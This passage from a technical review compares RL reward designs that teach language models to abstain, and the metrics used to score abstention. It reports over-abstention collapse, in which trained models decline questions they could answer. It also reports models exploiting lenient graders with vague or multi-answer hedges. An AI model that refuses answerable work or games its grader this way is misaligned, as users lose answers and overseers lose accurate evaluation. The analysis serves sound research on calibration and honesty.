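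A KARL label would have missed nearly all of this knowledge. If the model attempts a question with probability 0.008, a group of eight responses contains a correct answer about 6 per cent of the time. By update 8,000, the median probability of an attempt had fallen to 0.00002 or less. At that probability, fewer than one group in 6,000 would contain a correct answer. The experiment didn't use KARL's reward, but a label that depends on at least one correct answer in the group would be wrong here, whatever the reason the model didn't answer.

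Bottman and Oblomkov saw a similar effect on GSM8K. When the penalty for a wrong answer was about nine times the reward for a correct one, a 1.5-billion-parameter model declined to answer even problems it had always solved before training.

KARL's own results are much milder. With its reward applied from the start, Llama abstained on 50.0 per cent of Natural Questions. Some of those abstentions were avoidable. A version of the same model trained only for correctness answered 56.3 per cent correctly, so it must have correctly answered some questions that the abstaining model declined, amounting to at least 6.3 per cent of all the questions. Gao and colleagues don't report forced answers, which would show how many of the declined questions the abstaining model itself could answer. Their training goes through 19,200 questions once, which takes between 75 and 300 updates depending on the batch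 size. A longer run would better show whether abstention settles at 50 per cent or keeps rising.

### The opposite trap

If a policy never abstains, KARL has no abstentions to reward. Suppose all eight replies to the treaty question name the wrong treaty. KARL places the question beyond the boundary, which is reasonable because a model that always answers gives direct samples of p. But every reply earns −1, so every advantage is zero.

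If the model abstains with probability u, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains at least one abstention is 1 − (1 − u)^8. This is 34 per cent when u is 5 per cent, 8 per cent when u is 1 per cent and 0.8 per cent when u is 0.1 per cent. KARL had this shortage of abstentions when its first stage rewarded only correctness. The second stage had 9,600 questions and 76,800 rollouts. If none of those rollouts was an abstention, the average probability of abstaining was probably below 1 in 25,000.

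A lone abstention among wrong answers gets a large advantage, so a few abstentions might be enough to restart learning. That is a reason to keep some throughout training, as KARL's mixed first stage and the 5 per cent floor in *BAPO* do. A trainer could also insert an "I don't know" into groups that contain only wrong answers, although the inserted reply wouldn't be sampled from the policy.

### What each remedy measures

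The feedback loop arises because KARL's label measures p(1 − u), the chance of a correct reply, when the trainer wants to know p. The trainer can measure p directly with forced-answer samples, which are extra rollouts drawn with a prompt that doesn't offer abstention or with the words that begin a refusal blocked. All eight forced attempts at the treaty question will fail 6 per cent of the time, however often the model normally abstains. Chen and colleagues use rollouts without search in a similar way for tool calls.

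*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) blocked refusals in a model that often abstained after training. When forced to answer, the model failed on 86 per cent of the tasks it had previously declined, compared with 58 per cent of all tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the figures were 99 and 85 per cent. Most of the abstentions were therefore sensible, but the model could solve 14 per cent of the declined tasks in the first set. The true share may be higher, because blocking a refusal can push the model into text it wouldn't normally write and make its answer worse.

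Using forced samples for the label would stop KARL from rewarding mistaken abstentions, but it wouldn't get the model to start answering again. Suppose the forced samples show that the treaty question is solvable, while the ordinary group contains only abstentions and wrong answers. KARL then gives all of them −1, so every advantage is zero. To get the model answering again, the trainer could reward a wrong answer more than an abstention on solvable questions, as REIN does, or train the model directly on the correct forced answers, much as Chen and colleagues do with answers produced without search.

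Running eight forced rollouts for every question would double the number of samples. Re-testing only some of the questions that the model has stopped answering would take fewer. If the model has stopped answering 4,000 of 10,000 training questions, re-testing a tenth of those 4,000 on each pass adds 3,200 rollouts to the 80,000 ordinary ones. Each of these questions would then wait ten passes on average between tests. Re-testing would also require longer training than KARL's single pass.

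Zhang and colleagues test ability only once, using a version of the model that doesn't abstain. In their method, AWA-RL, the reward for refusing a question is 1 minus the question's measured success rate raised to a power between 0 and 1, which they call the courage factor. With a courage factor of 0.2, the treaty question's success rate of 0.3 becomes 0.79, so refusing earns 0.21. Zhang and colleagues treat 0.79 as the expected reward for answering, but a correct answer earns 1 with probability 0.3, so the expected reward is actually 0.3. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing when the success rate is above about 0.25. Under their assumption, that threshold would be 0.03.

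Because the estimates stay fixed, later abstentions can't corrupt them, but the estimates can become outdated as the model learns. AWA-RL also lowers the reward for refusing when a batch contains more refusals than the estimates predict. This can stop a general collapse, but it depends only on the overall refusal rate, so a model could match the predicted rate while refusing the wrong questions. With a courage factor of 0.2, the fine-tuned model answered 52.9 per cent correctly and refused 19.2 per cent. Compared with training that gave no reward for refusing, wrong answers fell by 15.7 points and correct ones by 2.3. The original model, which had collapsed under a fixed reward of 0.05, refused only 24.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues don't compare these fixed estimates with estimates from the current policy.

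*TIAR* avoids part of the problem without extra samples by excluding abstentions from the success rate. For the treaty question, its estimate averages 0.3 however often the model abstains. But if the model abstains 90 per cent of the time, 43 per cent of groups contain no attempts, and TIAR makes no adjustment for them. Most of the remaining groups contain only one attempt, so the estimate is usually either 0 or 1.

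KARL and BAPO delay the reward for abstention. This keeps u low while the model learns, so more questions are above the break-even point when the full reward begins, but it adds no new measurement. The same feedback can still start once the full reward is in place. BAPO's resampling gives little protection at that stage, because it stops once a group contains an abstention. Che and colleagues also prove that discarding groups with identical rewards and drawing new ones can't prevent collapse, because the expected push from the reward is unchanged for the same number of rollouts.

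Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report a confidence, c, between 0 and 1. The reward for this report is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the developer chooses a threshold and shows "I don't know" whenever the confidence is below it. Because the model never abstains during training, every rollout gives evidence about p.

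This score needs a separate reward for correctness. On the treaty question, an honest report of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 1. Che and colleagues show that a correctness reward greater than 1 removes the incentive to answer wrongly. In tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47 per cent to about 80 per cent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. They used a linear probe to read confidence from the model's internal state, so the results don't show whether a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

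### Vague answers

All of these measurements require a grader that can tell an answer from an abstention. KARL's policy learned to write vague replies when a language model did all the sorting. If the grader is generous to vague replies, the reward encourages them, because they never earn less than clear ones and sometimes earn more. A vague reply that mentions Gulistan can earn the same +1 as a clear one. A vague reply that mentions Turkmenchay can count as an abstention, which earns +1 if the group has no correct answer, while a clear reply of "Turkmenchay" always earns −1.

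Replies that name several possible answers can also make the label wrong. If the grader accepts "possibly Gulistan or Turkmenchay" as correct, the question counts as solvable, and every honest "I don't know" in the group gets a reward of −1. Forced-answer tests have the same weakness, because a model that can't refuse may list several possibilities instead.

KARL's phrase search stops the judge from calling a vague reply uncertain, but it can count some answers as abstentions. "The Treaty of Gulistan, but I don't know the date" would count as an abstention even though it answers the question. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a model trained with the three-way reward predicted that a chicken population would increase, then added that it didn't know the exact outcome. The reply counted as an abstention, so the prediction wasn't graded.

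Hedged answers can also pass as correct. When asked what type of database Library Literature and Information Science is, the model trained with KARL replied that it was "often a bibliographic or index database", and the judge counted the reply as correct. The judge's instructions reject self-contradictory answers but don't specifically mention answers that offer alternatives. A stricter format could require the whole reply to be either one answer or an exact refusal phrase, and count anything else as wrong.

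## Could a fixed penalty for wrong answers do the job?

Outdated labels, noisy samples and groups full of abstentions all cause trouble because the trainer is trying to estimate a boundary. A trainer could skip the estimate and use the same three rewards for every question: r_pos for a correct answer, r_abs for an abstention and r_neg for a wrong answer. An attempt with probability p of being correct then earns p·r_pos + (1 − p)·r_neg on average, which is more than r_abs when

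p > (r_abs − r_neg) / (r_pos − r_neg)

With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, the threshold is one half. The formula doesn't use a list of known questions, so it applies to whatever the model can do at the time. The table shows the treaty question as training raises p from 0.3 to 0.7.

| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability, p | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average reward for answering | −0.4 | +0.4 |
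| Reward for abstaining | 0 | 0 |
| Typical group of eight | 2 correct, 4 wrong, 2 abstentions | 4 correct, 2 wrong, 2 abstentions |
| Advantage of each abstention | +0.30 | −0.30 |

The rewards are the same at both steps, but the update first encourages abstention and later discourages it. An "I don't know" label saved at the early step would still encourage abstention at the later one. The update changes because GRPO compares each abstention's reward with the group's average, which is above zero when correct answers outnumber wrong ones. The group therefore acts as an implicit estimate of p. The balance point stays at 0.5 however often the model abstains, because swapping the correct and wrong answers in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. Under KARL's tracked reward, the balance point rises as the model abstains more often.

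Under GRPO, only the threshold set by the three rewards matters, because shifting or rescaling all three leaves the advantages unchanged. Rewards of 1, 0 and −3 train a model the same way as rewards of 1, 0.5 and −1, because both sets have a threshold of 0.75.

### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with GRPO and rewards of +1, 0 and −1, using questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages to consult. The prompt told the models to reason step by step and to answer "I don't know" if they were uncertain. A larger model judged the answers against the key. The table gives averages over CRAG and three other test sets, with and without retrieved documents.

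| Share of questions (%) | Untrained: correct | Untrained: wrong | Correctness-only: correct | Correctness-only: wrong | Three-way: correct | Three-way: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 32.1 | 53.1 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 31.0 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, documents | 37.7 | 54.1 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 44.4 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 22.7 | 61.4 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 18.6 | 12.9 |
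| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 38.6 | 46.5 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 37.6 | 14.6 |

The three-way reward removed well over half of the wrong answers in every row. Its effect on correct answers ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 4.1. The best-known result is for Llama on CRAG with documents, where wrong answers fell from 43.5 to 19.4 per cent and correct ones rose from 48.8 to 56.6 per cent. On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the same model abstained 84.5 per cent of the time, while the model rewarded only for correctness was wrong on nearly all of them.

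Wei and colleagues also tracked how often the model abstained in two kinds of training group. Abstention became more common in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, and less common in groups with abstentions and at least one correct answer. This is how a model should behave if the fixed reward remains suitable as its ability changes. However, they say the reward penalises abstention in every group of the second kind, but abstention has a positive advantage in the early group above, which has two correct answers and four wrong ones.

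### Adding boundary labels to TruthRL

Wei and colleagues then tried adding explicit labels. Before training, they sampled 256 responses to each question and labeled the question "out of knowledge" if none was correct. On those questions, they gave abstentions a reward of +1 and any other response −1. They left the rewards for the other questions unchanged.

| Average over four test sets, Llama with documents (%) | Correct | Wrong |
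|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only reward | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| Correctness-only reward with labels | 50.0 | 38.3 |
| Three-way reward | 44.4 | 18.8 |
| Three-way reward with labels | 42.1 | 18.9 |

Labels reduced wrong answers when used with the correctness-only reward. They lowered the share of correct answers on all four test sets when added to the three-way reward, and left wrong answers almost unchanged. Wei and colleagues suggest that the fixed labels did not reflect changes in what the model knew.

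Adding the labels to the three-way reward could hardly have helped, because under GRPO they can change the update only when they are wrong. If a group for a question marked "out of knowledge" contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the label changes the rewards from 0 and −1 to +1 and −1, but the advantages stay the same. The label makes a difference only if the group includes a correct answer, which then earns −1. The loss of 2.3 points of correct answers is a rough measure of the harm from wrong labels. Learning may not explain all the wrong labels, though. The 256 samples used a temperature of 0.6 and training used 1.0, so some correct answers may have appeared because sampling was more random during training.

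The correctness-only reward with labels is almost the same as KARL's reward with labels frozen at the start, a combination that KARL's own experiments didn't include. But with 256 samples, the test for labelling a question as known is very easy to pass. A question with p = 0.02 would fail it less than 1 per cent of the time, so the model would have been rewarded for abstaining on few questions. This may explain why 38.3 per cent of answers were still wrong, and it prevents a fair comparison with KARL's groups of eight.

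Wei and colleagues also tested refreshing the labels. They trained with DPO, building the pairs of preferred and rejected responses from the same 256-sample test. With one fixed set of pairs, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones averaged −10.1 points. When they rebuilt the pairs after each round of training, it rose to 12.6 after three rounds, then fell to −2.0 after a fourth. Plain TruthRL reached 25.6. Each round also added more training, so we can't credit the early gains to fresh labels alone.

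### Changing the reward for abstaining

If the threshold formula describes what models learn, a higher reward for abstention should make them decline questions with a higher p. Wei and colleagues tested three values of this reward with Llama on CRAG, using retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 |
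| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 |

Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 replaced 6.1 percentage points of correct answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones with abstentions. About 63 per cent of the lost answers were correct, which fits the formula's prediction of 50 to 75 per cent. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 1.1 points of correct answers and 7.5 points of wrong ones. Only 13 per cent of those were correct, below the predicted 25 to 50 per cent. The model trained at −0.5 was probably still guessing on questions it should have declined. These are net differences between single runs, so this check is only approximate.

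*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the same reward with two smaller models. It used MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Qwen-3-4B: correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
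| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 50.8 | 60.6 | 0.0 | 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 46.4 | 60.0 | 6.5 | 33.3 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 | 78.0 | 6.0 | 55.7 | 16.0 | 27.0 |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 48.0 | 41.0 | 10.3 |

Both models abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose, but Granite changed abruptly. It gets about half of these questions right, so with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, it earns about zero whether it answers everything or abstains on everything. Small differences in training could therefore determine whether it learns to answer or abstain. With identical rewards, Granite abstained on 78 per cent of the questions when GRPO started from the original model, and on 7 per cent when Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it with R-Tuning.

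Qwen's results suggest that training can also lower the reward it is meant to raise. Before training, Qwen answered 65.4 per cent of the questions correctly and 27.3 per cent incorrectly, which gives an average reward of 0.38 under the +1, 0 and −1 scheme. After training with that scheme, its average reward was 0.29. But Jha and colleagues tested it on only about 100 questions, so the drop could be due to chance.

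On MATH, where the answers are open-ended, the starting model mattered even more. The original Granite almost never abstained, so with an abstention reward of −0.25 GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and the model ended with 66 per cent correct, 34 per cent wrong and no abstentions. After R-Tuning and GRPO with an abstention reward of 0, it abstained on 96.1 per cent of the problems and answered only 1.9 per cent correctly. Graded with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the first model would have scored 0.32 per problem and the second about zero, so a much better policy than the second existed for the same original model. The fine-tuning is partly responsible, because the R-Tuned model answered only about a quarter of the problems correctly even when a penalty of 0.95 for abstaining kept it from doing so.

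### Putting the threshold in the question

Developers may want a higher threshold for medical advice than for a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues, whose argument about guessing appeared in the first section, propose that a test state its threshold, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which makes the threshold exactly t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. Their proposal mainly concerns benchmarks, but the same scores could serve as training rewards.

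*TIAR* describes a 2026 method by Wu and colleagues that keeps the rewards for correct and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and sets the abstention reward to 2t − 1, where the user chooses t. The threshold is again t, so GRPO would produce the same advantages as with Kalai and colleagues' penalties. In either case, the model has to learn whether its chance of success exceeds a threshold that varies from prompt to prompt. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* makes this comparison more explicit by training a model to report its probability of being correct and to abstain when that probability is below the user's threshold.

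### Rewards for accurate confidence

A trainer can also reward the model for reporting p accurately, and leave the choice of threshold until later. Wei and colleagues describe one such method, RLCR, by Damani and colleagues (2026). The model gives an answer and a confidence, c, between 0 and 1, and earns

Y − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts.

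Suppose p is 0.3 for the treaty question and the model reports a confidence of 0.9. It earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 when it is correct and −0.81 when it is wrong, an average of 0.3 × 0.99 − 0.7 × 0.81 = −0.27. If it reports 0.3 instead, it earns 0.51 or −0.09, an average of +0.09. The average for any report c is p² − (c − p)², so the best report is always c = p. When training raises p to 0.7, the model earns 0.33 on average if it still reports 0.3 and 0.49 if it reports 0.7. The reward pushes the model to update its confidence without any boundary label.

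Wei and colleagues object that a model trained this way always answers, so it will still give false answers to questions beyond its knowledge. A developer can deal with this by hiding low-confidence answers, as Che and colleagues do.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) replaces the numerical confidence with a choice between "sure" and "unsure", and counts "unsure" as an abstention. The method samples ten answers to each question and uses a smaller language model to group answers with the same meaning. The model earns a reward for labeling an answer "sure" if its group contains at least five of the ten answers, and "unsure" otherwise.

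This method tracks the current policy, but it measures agreement among the answers rather than correctness. If three of the ten answers name Gulistan and seven name Turkmenchay, the rule rewards "sure" for Turkmenchay and "unsure" for Gulistan. An and Xu add a reward for correct answers to keep the model from settling on one wrong answer, but the confidence reward still favours certainty about Turkmenchay.

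An and Xu trained Llama3-8B on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and also tested it on three other sets. On those three, their method had the highest combined score for keeping known answers and declining unknown questions. On Pararel, R-Tuning scored higher, at 79.0 against 74.3. On Natural Questions, however, the trained model gave a correct, "sure" answer to only 21.7 per cent of questions, whereas the model had answered 37.1 per cent correctly before training. An and Xu didn't compare their method with the fixed three-way reward, so the results don't show whether measuring agreement adds anything to a simple penalty.

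### Adjusting for difficulty

*TIAR* derives its adjustment for difficulty from the opportunity cost of abstaining. If a share p̂ of the group's attempts are correct, abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p̂ and gives up an expected gain of p̂. The method adds the difference, 1 − 2p̂, to the abstention's advantage.

The fixed reward already favours abstention when p is below one half and answering when p is above it, although the paper argues that this reward treats all questions as equally difficult. TIAR's adjustment changes sign at the same point, so it strengthens the existing incentive without moving the threshold. In the later group from the start of this section, which has four correct answers and two wrong ones, an adjustment of −0.33 lowers an abstention's advantage from −0.30 to −0.63.

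This may explain why TIAR improved so little over the fixed reward. Both abstention quality and accuracy collapsed when the researchers multiplied the adjustment by 0.3, although multipliers of 0, 0.5 and 1 all worked. A smooth change in the reward shouldn't cause a collapse at only one of these values, so it may have been one bad run.

### When training misses the best policy

The threshold formula gives the policy that earns the most reward, but training may not reach that policy. If p is 0.3 on the treaty question, the fixed reward immediately pushes the model to abstain, even if a few hundred more updates would have raised p to 0.7. This suits the model's current ability but can stop that ability from improving. If abstention then spreads to easier questions, the model falls into the abstention trap described earlier.

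If a policy trained another way earns more of the same reward, it can reveal such a failure. The average three-way reward can be calculated from Gao and colleagues' results by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. KARL's models earned more of this reward than the models trained on it in seven of eight combinations of model and test set. The largest gap was for Llama on BioASQ, at 48.2 points against 35.0. On Natural Questions, which supplied the training data, KARL was ahead for Llama and behind for Qwen, so most of its advantage came from carrying over better to new kinds of question. These results support the claim that training on the fixed reward can miss a better policy, but they don't show that labels solve the problem, because KARL also uses a different schedule.

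The grader can cause the same failure. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with a rule-based check, TruthRL abstained on 96.4 per cent of CRAG questions and answered none correctly. If a strict check marks only half of the model's correct answers as correct, a question with p = 0.7 appears to have p = 0.35, and the fixed reward then favours abstaining.

The two groups nevertheless report different results for the same reward. For Llama on Natural Questions without documents, Wei and colleagues found that correct answers barely changed, from 43.9 to 43.8 per cent, while Gao and colleagues found a loss of 3.8 points and twice as much abstention. Both groups used the same learning rate, judge model and penalty for moving away from the reference model. But Wei and colleagues let the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while Gao and colleagues asked for a direct answer of at most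 64. Training length probably differed too. *TIAR* reports that TruthRL's training set had 656 questions, which would take about ten updates per pass with batches of 64. Gao and colleagues' single pass took 300 updates at that batch size.

The starting model may matter most. The next table compares each untrained model's score with the change in its correct answers after training with the three-way reward. Each row uses the test set that matches the training data.

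| Source and setting | Correct minus wrong before training (points) | Change in correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen, documents | +10.6 | +1.4 |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama, documents | +5.3 | +7.8 |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama, no documents | −4.4 | −1.4 |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama | −16.6 | −3.8 |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen, no documents | −17.4 | −5.7 |
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen | −21.5 | −11.1 |

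Correct answers increased in the two cases where the untrained model was right more often than wrong, and decreased in the other four. This fits Che and colleagues' analysis, in which collapse happens only if answering every question loses reward on average. But both increases came from models with documents, so they could instead reflect the models learning to read those documents better. Still, the pattern makes the two papers look much more compatible than their conclusions suggest.

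A fixed penalty therefore seems a sensible first choice when the grader is reliable and the model answers most of its training questions correctly. There is fairly good evidence that training can miss the best policy for weaker models, but it doesn't establish that the trainer needs boundary labels. A trainer could instead start with an abstention reward of −0.5, which puts the threshold at 0.25, and raise the reward to 0 as the model improves. Neither group reports such a run, which would be a demanding comparison for KARL.

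## How should a model be scored once its boundary has moved?

Outdated labels can distort evaluation as well as training. To judge whether a model abstains on the right questions, an evaluator has to know which ones it could have answered. Several papers determine this from the model as it was before training. If the model has since learned some of the answers, the score may leave out those correct answers or even count them as mistakes.

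### Scoring against the starting model

An and Xu train a model to mark its answers "sure" or "unsure". They call a question known if the model answers it correctly before this training, and unknown if it doesn't. They then check whether the trained model still answers the known questions and abstains on the unknown ones. Their table of outcomes has a dash instead of a count for unknown questions that the trained model answers correctly.

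Suppose a test has 400 questions, half of them known, and the model has learned to answer 50 of the unknown ones.

| Before training | Correct after | Wrong after | Abstained after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 170 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Unknown | 50 | 30 | 120 | 200 |

In the top row, the model still answered 170 questions correctly and got 10 wrong, through forgetting or bad luck. Some of the 20 abstentions may be correct even though they look like over-abstention, because the model may have forgotten those answers. In the bottom row, the 50 correct answers are mostly gains from training, with perhaps a few lucky guesses, and the 30 wrong answers are mostly guesses the model should have withheld. Some of the 120 abstentions that look correct may not be. If the treaty question is among them and its success probability p has risen from 0.3 to 0.7, the model is now withholding an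 answer it would usually get right.

An and Xu's answering score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct and respond to known questions, and recall is the share of known questions it still answers correctly. The abstention score is calculated the same way for abstentions on unknown questions, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the answering and abstention scores. The results depend on what happens to the 50 learned questions.

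| Treatment of the 50 questions | Answering | Abstention | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 82.9 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Counted as failures to abstain | 73.9 | 70.6 | 72.2 |
| Counted with the 170 correct answers | 86.3 | 82.8 | 84.5 |
| Model abstains on all 50 instead | 82.9 | 87.2 | 85.0 |

Under all three rules, the model would have had a higher combined score if it had declined the 50 questions instead of answering them correctly.

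On Pararel, Llama's share of correct answers rose from 48.8 to 59.4 per cent, so at least 10.6 per cent of the questions belong in the cell that the table marks with a dash. An and Xu don't explain how they counted these questions. Their answering score of 83.3 fits the third rule. The score couldn't have exceeded 79.4 under the second rule, and the first would give 83.3 only if the model had kept essentially every answer it had before training.

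The before-and-after comparison also mixes training with a change of prompt. An and Xu tested the starting model with six examples of direct answers, but gave the abstention methods three examples of answering and three of abstaining. Changing the prompt alone cut the starting Llama model's correct answers on Natural Questions from 37.1 to 18.1 per cent.

*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) includes cells for questions that the model newly answers correctly, but its main scores leave them out. Its prudence score is the share of questions the trained model declines, among those that the starting model failed and the trained model still doesn't answer correctly. In the example, this is 120 out of 150, or 80 per cent. The over-conservativeness score is the share of known questions that the trained model declines, or 10 per cent. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness,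 or 85 per cent. If the trained model declined the 50 learned questions instead of answering them correctly, its honesty score would rise to 87.5 per cent.

A human label can replace the starting model's results, as in the outcome table of *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention. This works for questions that nobody could answer, but not for ordinary facts.

### Measures that need no split

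The simplest alternative is to report the rates of correct answers (T), abstentions (U) and wrong answers (F), which don't depend on what the starting model knew. In the example, these are 55, 35 and 10 per cent. Coverage, 1 − U, is the share of questions the model attempts, which is 65 per cent here. Accuracy on attempts, T / (1 − U), is about 85 per cent. Neither measure is enough alone, because a model can raise its accuracy on attempts by answering only the easiest questions.

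*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that use retrieved documents, shows why the rates need to be read together. Trust-Align 3B, which was fine-tuned to abstain, answered 22.7 per cent of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 49.1 per cent for the model it was trained from. On the questions it attempted, its accuracy was 52.2 per cent, close to the original model's 50.3.

Trust-Align 3B declined 395 answerable questions, and the original model had answered 43.2 per cent of those correctly. If the fine-tuned model had declined questions at random, that figure would have been about 49 per cent, so it was only slightly better than chance at choosing which ones to decline. The 7B version declined 401 answerable questions. Its original model had answered 52.4 per cent of those correctly, compared with 57.9 per cent of all the answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* concludes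 that the fine-tuning replaced attempts with abstentions without improving the tradeoff between them.

### What the Rely score favours

Gao and colleagues combine the three rates into a reliability score taken from the earlier work on RLKF:

Rely = (1 − U)(1 − F) + UT

Because the three rates add up to 1, the formula simplifies to T + U(1 − U). For KARL on Natural Questions, T = 0.427 and U = 0.406, so the score is 0.427 + 0.406 × 0.594 = 0.668. A model that never abstains has a Rely score equal to its share of correct answers, which is 0.563 for Llama trained only for correctness.

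The bonus for abstaining, U(1 − U), depends only on how often the model abstains, not on which questions it declines. The second row of this table shows what would happen if the correctness-only model withheld 22 per cent of its answers at random.

| Llama on Natural Questions | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Accuracy on attempts (%) | Rely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only GRPO | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 56.3 | 0.563 |
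| Same, with random abstention | 43.9 | 22.0 | 34.1 | 56.3 | 0.611 |
| Fixed three-way reward (TruthRL) | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 75.2 | 0.598 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 71.9 | 0.668 |

Random abstention closes nearly half of the gap to KARL and overtakes TruthRL, although it involves no judgement about what the model knows.

The formula also implies an odd threshold for abstaining. Replacing a few answers with abstentions raises the score only if the share of correct answers among them is below 1 − 2U. A model that never abstains therefore gains by withholding any answer that isn't certain to be correct. At an abstention rate of 25 per cent, the threshold is one half. Above 50 per cent, further abstention always lowers the score, even if every answer it replaces is wrong. An and Xu illustrate the problem with a test containing only unanswerable questions. A model that declines them all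 scores 0, while one that declines half and invents answers to the rest scores 0.25.

Models with very different rates of wrong answers can also get similar scores. Without its second stage, KARL scores 0.654, with 31.4 per cent wrong answers. With the correctness-only reward on 75 per cent of the first stage's data, it scores 0.642, with 13.7 per cent wrong answers.

An evaluator who can say how many correct answers one wrong answer should cancel could use T − cF instead, where c is that number. Of the three trained models in the table, the correctness-only one is best if c is below about 0.5, KARL is best between 0.5 and 1.5, and TruthRL is best above that. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the case for REIN also depends on how much wrong answers matter. REIN answered an average of 71.5 per cent of questions correctly across four test sets, while S²R, which never abstains, reached 74.1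 per cent. They recommend answering every question when wrong answers carry no penalty.

### Comparing models at equal coverage

A model that answers fewer questions is usually more accurate on those it does answer, so models that abstain at different rates are hard to compare. One solution is to get an answer and a confidence score from each model for every question, then measure accuracy on the same share of each model's answers, taking the most confident first. Huang and colleagues did this on GSM8K, keeping 90 per cent of the answers, and included BARREL, another method that trains models to recognise their limits, in the comparison.

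| Method | Accuracy on all questions (%) | Accuracy at 90% coverage (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.4 | 82.0 | +2.6 |
| BARREL | 85.0 | 87.7 | +2.7 |
| TruthRL | 84.0 | 88.0 | +4.0 |
| REIN | 88.1 | 92.2 | +4.1 |

REIN's accuracy is 4.2 points higher than TruthRL's at 90 per cent coverage, but it is also 4.1 points higher when both models answer everything. The comparison is therefore good evidence that REIN solves more of these problems, but not that it is better at deciding which answers to withhold. If all the withheld answers had been wrong, REIN's accuracy would have reached 97.9 per cent and TruthRL's 93.3. Each model achieved a little over 40 per cent of the gain it could have made by withholding only wrong answers.

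An evaluator can compare confidence scores alone by keeping the answers fixed. Huang and colleagues did this for REIN on GSM8K. At 90 per cent coverage, accuracy was 89.6 per cent when they ranked answers by the probability the model gave to the text, 91.9 per cent when they used agreement among sixteen samples, and 92.2 per cent when they used the model's written reflection.

A ranking can look better at one coverage level than at another, so evaluators also plot the error rate at every level and report the area under the curve, where lower is better. The reflections did about as well as agreement among samples on this measure too.

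Comparing models at equal coverage doesn't show whether a model declines questions at the right rate when it is free to do so. It also requires answers to questions the model would normally decline, and Huang and colleagues don't explain how they obtained those answers. Given that freedom, REIN declined 6.2 per cent of the GSM8K questions and answered 85.0 per cent of all the questions correctly, 3.1 points less than when it had to answer every one. If the extra correct answers came from the declined questions, the model could answer about half of those questions. But in the 64-sample check described earlier, only about 17 per cent of the declined questions received any correct answer. These results are hard to reconcile unless requiring an answer also changed the model's responses to other questions.

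### Testing the trained model again

A sounder test would measure the trained model's boundary directly. The evaluator first runs the normal test, in which the model may abstain, then samples perhaps 64 forced answers to each question. The share that are correct is the new estimate of p. If one wrong answer cancels c correct ones, the threshold formula from the previous section puts the cutoff for answering at p = c / (1 + c), or one half when c = 1.

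*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option makes models less likely to answer problems they can solve. An estimate of p from such a prompt would therefore be too low.

Suppose the evaluator re-tests the model from the 400-question example with a threshold of one half.

| After re-testing | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Total |
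|---|---|---|---|---|
| p is 0.5 or more | 210 | 10 | 37 | 257 |
| p is below 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 103 | 143 |

Under the old labels, the model over-abstained on 20 of 200 known questions, or 10 per cent. Under the re-test, it over-abstained on 37 of 257, or 14 per cent. The re-test adds 25 questions that the model has learned but still declines, and removes 8 whose answers it has forgotten. It also separates the 30 wrong answers that the model should have withheld from the 10 that were bad luck on questions worth attempting.

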